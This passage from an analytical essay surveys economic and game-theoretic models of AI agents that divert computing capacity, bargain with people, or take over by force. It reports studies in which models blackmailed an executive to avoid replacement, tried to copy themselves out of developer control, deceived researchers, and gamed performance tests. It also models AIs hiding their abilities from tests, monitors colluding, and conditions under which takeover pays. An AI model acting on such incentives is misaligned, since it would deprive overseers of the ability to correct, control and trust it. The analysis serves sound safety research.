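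A system that protects its goals from change would also protect the wrong goals if its training had gone badly. Hadfield and Koh compare reward functions to incomplete contracts. A court can sometimes repair an incomplete contract, but a system that resists correction would keep its developers from fixing a mistake in its reward function.

Without a court, repeated dealings might still lead both sides to keep their promises. Carlier and Davidson doubt that this would restrain AI systems more powerful than the police and the army, since they could copy themselves to do the work instead of cooperating with people. The coup models are more encouraging as long as q is well below 1. They also show that a government can sometimes afford to pay an army that is certain to win. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of civil war, it could do so because the generals would run the economy badly.

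Capable AI systems might run the economy better than people do. If they could collect 120 by ruling, a government with revenue of 100 could keep them loyal only if q were below about 0.83. If they could collect 1,000, q could be no higher than 0.1. The better the agent is than the principal at using what it takes, the lower the q at which the principal can no longer pay the rent.

### Would people stop using disloyal AI?

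Carlier and Davidson offer another reason to expect contracts with AI to remain enforceable. If people found they could not hold AI systems to their contracts, they would quickly stop using those systems, so any still in use would be ones people could control. This assumes that people would notice the problem while they could still stop, and that they would not lose too much by stopping.

OpenAI recently did something like what they predicted. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed in September that, because of safety concerns, it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due out in October and was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In internal tests, it tried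 to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had assigned. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

OpenAI made this costly refusal before giving the model to customers, when refusing is easiest. But the company kept selling AI agents. GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

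A refusal like this also depends on bad behaviour appearing in tests. Suppose that 80 of 100 models are loyal, 10 misbehave in tests, and 10 behave well in tests but would misbehave later. Rejecting the models that fail reduces the disloyal share from 20 percent to about 11 percent, or 10 of the remaining 90. Christiano worries that if developers keep selecting models that seem trustworthy, the remaining disloyal ones will be those that are best at seeming so.

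A model may also behave well only because it is too weak to gain from misbehaving. We can then infer little from its good behaviour about what it would cost to keep a more capable model loyal, since q would be higher for that model.

Companies may have reason to accept risks that are bad for everyone else. Suppose an AI agent earns a company 10 but has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs the company 100 and other people 5,000. The company gains 9 on average, while other people lose 50. Carlier and Davidson recognise that when competition is strong, as in wartime, a principal might benefit from delegating to a risky AI system even though humanity as a whole would be worse off.

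Stopping may itself provoke the agent. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. Each model had a harmless business goal and could send emails. Some models learned that the company planned to replace them, or that its new plans conflicted with their goal. In a scenario that combined both, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 percent of runs. According to Rauba and colleagues' summary of the study, models reliably behaved well only when they faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals.

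The result resembles the case of the shop manager who learns she is about to lose her job and no longer has future pay to protect. But the models may have been following a pattern from their training data instead of weighing costs and benefits. The researchers also designed the scenarios to leave few good alternatives, and the models are more than a year old. The study shows that a threat of replacement can trigger misbehaviour in a simulation, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary workplace.

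## Formal models of AI agents that divert or take resources

Since Hanson asked for a concrete model, researchers have modelled AI agents that divert resources, bargain over them or fight for them. The models differ mostly in their assumptions about what can still restrain the agents.

### Diverting computing capacity

An AI agent can embezzle computing capacity much as an inspector can embezzle cash. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models an economy in which companies give computing capacity to AI agents, and each agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task. For example, a software company's agent could use the capacity to write good software, or to pass performance tests without delivering it. The agent's objective includes both the company's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't control how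 the agent uses the capacity.

Each unit that the agent diverts adds less to its score than the one before. It diverts capacity until

m × profit from one more unit of useful work = score from one more unit diverted,

where m is the share of profit that the company can expect to keep. This share is below 1 because of the risk of a common loss, a disaster that destroys part of the whole economy's output. The more capacity all the agents divert, the more likely the disaster becomes. Pinter mentions the Hugging Face hacking incident of July 2026 as a reminder that an AI agent's unauthorised actions can harm other companies.

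Falling wages limit how much agents divert. When agents divert capacity, companies have less use for the human engineers who work alongside them. The number of engineers is fixed, so their wages fall until companies want to employ them all again. Lower wages make an extra unit of useful AI work more profitable, so each agent gives up more by diverting capacity. Product prices can also limit diversion. If agents neglect one industry, its product becomes scarcer and more expensive, which makes useful work there more valuable.

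The common loss weakens this restraint because it reduces profits but not scores. An agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the company's income. An agent that expects a disaster therefore has less reason to do useful work.

### Low and high diversion in the same economy

In one of Pinter's examples, the common loss destroys 99 percent of output. If this loss could never happen, the agents would divert only about 1.4 percent of their capacity. When the risk is included, three levels of diversion are consistent with what the agents expect.

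| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| Chance of the common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Share of profit companies expect to keep (m) | 86% | 18% | 2.3% |
| Profit from one more unit of useful work, before any loss | 0.21 | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| Score from one more unit diverted | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

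At high diversion, useful work is so scarce that an extra unit is worth five times as much as at low diversion. But companies expect to keep so little of their profit that the agents still prefer the unauthorised task. Low diversion sustains itself because agents who expect a small risk have good reason to do useful work, which keeps the risk small. If agents based each forecast on the previous result, a small error at the middle level would push diversion towards the high or low level.

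A small change in the agents' goals can therefore have a large effect. If the weight they put on the unauthorised task rose by about 18 percent, only high diversion would remain possible. Returning the weight to its old value might not bring diversion back down, because high diversion would still be consistent with what the agents expected.

Pinter chose these numbers for illustration, and asked four AI models for three assessments each to get a sense of more plausible ones. Their central estimates imply a single outcome in which agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity and the yearly chance of a common loss is at most 1.3 percent. These estimates are the models' opinions, and the low diversion comes mostly from their assumptions. Two of their 36 scenarios imply chances of loss of about 68 and 83 percent.

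In Pinter's one-industry model, companies also tend to install too much AI capacity because each ignores its effect on wages and on the common risk. With two industries, they can instead install too little, because more capacity in one industry makes the other's product relatively scarce, which can draw the other industry's agents back to useful work. A tax on AI capacity might then help in one industry and do harm in the other.

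One AI system might direct the agents of many companies. Its diversion would lower the wages that all those companies pay, which gives it a reason to divert more, but would also put all their profits at risk. At low diversion in the example above, the risk to profits is about 36 times as large as the wage effect, so a large controller would divert less than many small agents. This result depends on the disaster being as destructive as in the example, and on the controller caring about the companies' profits.

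### Checking the agents' work

Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for software that doesn't work. This reduces diversion, but less than each owner expects, because when every company does it, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable again. Companies would buy slightly too much verification if there were no common risk, but with that risk they may buy too much or too little. Pinter finds a clearer gain from moving a little money from computing capacity to verification, which lowers the risk without sacrificing useful output.

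Pinter assumes that owners can always buy more verification at a steadily rising cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu are less hopeful in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), because people have limited time to check work that AI produces ever more cheaply. They argue that companies will therefore gain by using agents whose work nobody has checked, while other people bear much of the risk. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because systems with the same blind spots would give false confidence.

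In honesty-wage terms, verification raises the chance of detection, and Catalini and colleagues expect that chance to fall as agents take on longer, more complicated tasks. But even Pinter's high-diversion agents never take over a company. Owners still decide how much capacity to install, and people still receive all the wages and profits.

### Bargaining with an AI that needs people less

An AI that controls resources itself can bargain over them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats people and AI as two sides dividing one unit of resources, and asks when people end up at least as well off as they were before AI. The model uses five quantities:

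- Capability, κ, is how much the AI achieves towards its own goal with one unit of resources.
- Independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people.
- The cost k is what people can make the AI lose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- The share x is what people need to match their position before AI.
- Alignment, α, is the weight the AI puts on people's welfare, from 0 to 1. It puts the rest on its own goal.

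The share x can be small because AI makes resources more productive. In Mohseni's main formula, x is 0.1 if people can do ten times as much with each unit of resources as before.

Suppose the AI has no alignment. If it leaves people the share x, it produces κ(1 − x). If bargaining fails, it is left with κ(θ − k). It prefers the deal only if

x < 1 − θ + k.

This is a no-seizure constraint in which the AI knows exactly what it would get by breaking with people, so q does not appear. People have leverage because the AI needs them (measured by 1 − θ) and because they can hurt it (measured by k).

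Suppose people need a share of x = 0.1, and production does not require them to have more. At θ = 0.8, the AI would give up as much as 0.2 to keep people's cooperation, so they can have what they need. At θ = 0.95, it would give up only 0.05, so people can keep 0.1 only if k is above 0.05. If the AI needs nothing from people, they can keep 0.1 only if k is above 0.1.

Capability, κ, cancels out of the constraint, but it affects k. Suppose people could destroy 6 units of the AI's output. If κ is 100, k is 0.06, which is just enough to make the AI leave people 0.1 when θ is 0.95. If κ is 1,000, the same damage gives a k of 0.006, which is too little.

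People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. Suppose an AI depends on people completely but needs them to have only 5 percent of the resources to keep working, and people would lose half their welfare if bargaining failed. An AI that could dictate terms would give them 5 percent of the resources, and they would have about 62 percent of their pre-AI welfare. They would accept because refusing would leave them with 50 percent.

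The AI's dependence on people also protects only those it cannot replace. If several groups can supply the same chips or labour, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could do well while everyone else lost out.

### How much alignment people would need

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, it will leave them the share x only if it cares about them. Doing so costs it κx of its own output. On Mohseni's scale, people's welfare before AI was about 0.632, so the AI must satisfy α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × κx, or

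α > κx/(κx + 0.632).

An AI with all the bargaining power needs to care even more, because it would give people extra resources only while it valued the last unit more in their hands than in its own. With x = 0.1:

| Capability κ | Minimum alignment under any bargaining | Alignment needed if the AI dictates terms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

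The exact figures depend on the units used to measure the AI's output and people's welfare. The claim that the required alignment approaches 1 depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, another unit of resources becomes worth more and more to it compared with what that unit is worth to people. An AI that wanted to compute as many digits of pi as possible could always use more resources, while one that wanted to run a railway on time would probably reach a point where more resources didn't help.

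If the premise is false, moderate alignment may be enough. Suppose κ rises from 10 to 1,000, but people also become a hundred times better at using resources, so that x falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Then κx stays at 1 and the minimum alignment stays at 0.61. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that x can fall so far, because people will still need land, food and energy.

If people also want to be able to correct the AI, it must be somewhat aligned even if its goals are limited. The more effective their corrections are, the more the AI must care about people to accept being corrected.

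### Promises, tests and monitors

People may be able to stop the development of a more independent AI while they still have leverage. Suppose their welfare is now 0.70. A stronger AI could give them 0.80 and still be better off itself, but once it was stronger it would offer only 0.50. If people foresee this, they stop its development, and both sides miss out on the gains. The AI is in much the same position as a new democracy that promises to keep paying its soldiers, because neither can bind itself to keep its promise later.

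A binding promise from the AI would solve the problem, but Mohseni points out that the AI may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. People are also in a better position to demand such a promise early. A moderately aligned AI can make wasteful halts more common than an unaligned one does. In one of Mohseni's examples, the moderately aligned AI gives people a better deal today, so they have more to protect, and they stop halting only when the AI's alignment is close to 1.

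People also need to know how capable the AI is. Suppose they would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable. Suppose also that continuing to operate is worth 10 to such an AI, hiding its ability lowers its payoff by 2, and tests expose half of the AIs that hide. It then gains 5 − 2 = 3 on average by hiding, whether or not it is aligned, as long as it wants to continue. When highly capable AIs are not too common, they all hide their ability. People then learn little from a poor test result, and they cannot conclude from a discovered deception that the AI is misaligned.

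Mohseni also considers a population of AI systems in which those that keep more resources spread faster. An aligned system that gives people a tenth of its resources spreads more slowly than a misaligned one that gives them nothing, unless monitors take enough from misaligned systems to offset the difference. If monitors take half the resources of every misaligned system they catch, they have to catch at least one in five to offset it.

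If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, fewer will report misconduct as misaligned systems spread. Suppose monitors would catch half of the misaligned systems if every monitor were honest. Misaligned systems then die out if they start at less than 60 percent of the population and take over if they start at more. If better hiding cuts this detection rate from a half to a quarter, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

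### When bargaining ends in war

The deals in Mohseni's model can be bad for people even if no one fights. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) asks when AIs and humans would fail to reach a deal. Goldstein uses a standard model of war in which fighting destroys some of what is in dispute, so both sides could do better by agreeing.

Suppose an AI would win a war with probability q = 0.3, and the war would destroy a fifth of all resources. From fighting, the AI can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the original resources and people can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Any deal that divides all the resources and gives the AI between 0.24 and 0.44 is better for both than war.

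The two sides can find such a deal only if they roughly agree about q. Suppose a fifth of resources would be lost without a deal. If the AI thinks q is 0.6 and people think it is 0.3, the AI will want at least 0.48 of the resources and people at least 0.56, which adds up to more than the total. A deal is impossible whenever the AI's estimate exceeds people's by more than 0.25.

Goldstein expects large disagreements because scores on AI tests are weak evidence of who would win a war between humans and AIs, no such war has ever happened, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. Some people may also put q at zero because they cannot imagine an AI as anything but an obedient tool.

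The two sides must also be able to keep their promises, which is difficult if the AI is becoming more powerful. Suppose there is one unit of resources to divide this year and another next year, and a war this year decides who gets both. People expect 2 × 0.56 = 1.12 from fighting now. If q will rise to 0.95 by next year, the AI could then leave them with as little as 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Even if it gave them everything this year, peace would be worth only 1.04 to them, so they fight. A smaller or more gradual rise in q would make a deal easier to reach.

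Some bargains would change q, since accepting an off-switch weakens an AI and winning the right to improve itself strengthens it. A ruler who shares power faces the same difficulty. A war with an AI may also be harder to contain, because the AI may have no cities, civilians or borders that each side could agree to spare.

Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow and letting AI systems take part in democratic politics. The analysis covers AI systems with roughly human-level power. Much stronger systems would have little to fear from a war, so they would have little reason to bargain.

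### An agent that is sure to win

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a takeover that always succeeds, so q is 1. An AI earns 1 in each period, and people shut it down with probability p per period unless it takes over. A takeover costs it C once, plus that period's earnings. With a discount factor of β, it takes over only if

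C < β/(1 − β) − 1/[1 − β(1 − p)].

The first term is what the AI earns after a takeover, and the second is what it can expect to earn if it stays under human control.

| Discount factor β | Chance of shutdown p | Value of staying loyal | Value of takeover before its cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | none |

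A patient AI would give up a lot to remove even a small risk of shutdown. Saklakov concludes that peace is possible only if the AI would lose by taking over, either because its values rule it out or because it would have to give up too much. Otherwise, people who understood its incentives would try to shut it down first.

This result depends heavily on success being certain. If the patient AI in the first row would get nothing after a failed attempt, a takeover with q = 0.5 would be worth 49.5 to it even if the attempt cost nothing, so it would do better to stay loyal.

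The model also leaves out pay. If people could raise the patient AI's earnings by 97 percent for as long as it stayed loyal, it would have no reason to take over, even if a takeover cost it nothing. Such a raise is a version of the coup wage. Reducing the yearly risk of shutdown to less than about one in 10,000 would also work, but the AI would have to believe that people would keep their word.

### Giving AI agents something to lose

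People who can't credibly promise an AI a safe future may still be able to trade with it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. They expect this to make people safer, whether or not AI systems are conscious.

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between people and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals are a 40 percent match with the company's, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals are an 80 percent match. The AI therefore has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act against it.

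Suppose each side gets 3 from peace and 1 from a war in which both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1. If trade raises the value of peace to 7 for each side, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so each needs some reason to trust the other.

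Salib and Goldstein think other legal changes would help less. Fines and punishments hardly deter an AI that already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off benefits the AI only at people's expense, and people could withdraw it later. A contract in which people and the AI promise not to destroy each other is no use, because after a serious breach nobody would be left to sue. But a court could enforce billions of small exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cancer treatment. An AI with property and future trade also has something to lose, so the law could punish it for fraud or violence.

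Sekatskaya (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy. *Against Coercion* argues that threatening AI systems with retraining or deletion teaches them to hide their goals, and proposes a social contract that benefits both sides. Its evidence includes a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues. In one setting, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy itself out of its developer's control between 35 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent when it had no information about new training. The model is now old and the researchers designed the situation, so the experiment doesn't show that legal rights would have changed the model's behaviour.

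The rights would give an AI an efficiency wage in the form of gains from trade. Suppose trade with people is worth 5 a year to an AI, or 100 in total if it discounts the future at 5 percent. Seizing everything is worth 1,000 if it succeeds, and a failed attempt would leave the AI with nothing. If the probability of success, q, is 0.05, an attempt is worth 50 on average and the AI prefers to trade. If q is 0.2, an attempt is worth 200 and the AI prefers to seize everything, even though courts can enforce each small contract.

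Property rights could also raise q, since an AI could spend what it earned on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein think the incentive to keep trading would usually outweigh this danger. They also suggest that the law could penalise AI systems for accumulating power. The example of the agent that saved its pay shows why these penalties would need to apply early.

Mohseni objects that the value of trade disappears as the AI becomes independent. Salib and Goldstein answer a related worry with the principle of comparative advantage: an AI that is better at everything may still pay people to do less valuable tasks because its own time is so valuable. Mohseni replies that people must also contribute enough to cover what they need. If x = 0.1 and people have no other leverage, their work must add more than a tenth of the AI's total output. Salib and Goldstein themselves exclude the most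 capable systems, which they say "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted by Mohseni).

According to Mohseni, Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them, because satisfying them would take few resources. Barnett (2024) wrote in a post titled *AI Rights for Human Safety* that Salib and Goldstein's paper of the same name matched many of his own thoughts about governing AI.

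Mohseni's constraint gives this argument some support. When θ is 1, people can keep what they need if x is below k. Suppose again that people can destroy 6 units of the AI's output. If κ is 50 and x is 0.1, then k is 0.12 and they are safe. If κ rises to 500 and people also become ten times better at using resources, k falls to 0.012 and x falls to 0.01, so they are still safe. If κ rises to 500 but x stays at 0.1, they are in danger.

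Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if the AI can get all it wants without their resources. But an AI with insatiable goals would want those resources too, and it could get them without a war by outbidding people for land, energy and materials.

### Who enforces the deal

| Model | What the AI can do | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Pinter | Divert capacity | Its interest in profit, and any verification owners buy; people keep control of their companies |
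| Mohseni | Bargain for resources | Its need for people, the damage they can do, or its care for them |
| Goldstein | Fight or make a deal | The cost of war |
| Saklakov | Take over with certainty | The cost of takeover, or its own values |
| Salib and Goldstein | Attack, or trade peacefully | Future trade, which courts make possible by enforcing small contracts |

Pinter's model is closest to ordinary economic models because an outside authority still protects the owners' property. This helps explain why its AI agents cause so little harm at most of the parameter values Pinter collected. In Goldstein's model, nobody enforces anything, so the deal lasts only if each side finds it worth keeping every year.

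A legal system might outlast people's ability to enforce it. Mohseni mentions Hanson's view that people could live on income from property under a law that everyone accepts, including AI systems. Suppose ten AI systems each own 100 units of property and people own 10 in total. If the AI systems took the people's property and split it equally, each would gain 1. But if this precedent made each of them 2 percent more likely to lose its own 100 later, its expected loss of 2 would exceed its gain, so it would do better to uphold the law.

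Mohseni replies that the AI systems would then be the enforcers, so people's safety would depend on those systems' goals. The systems might decide that robbing people set no precedent for robbing each other. Copies of a single model might also act together, and would then have little reason to expect that one of them would be robbed next.
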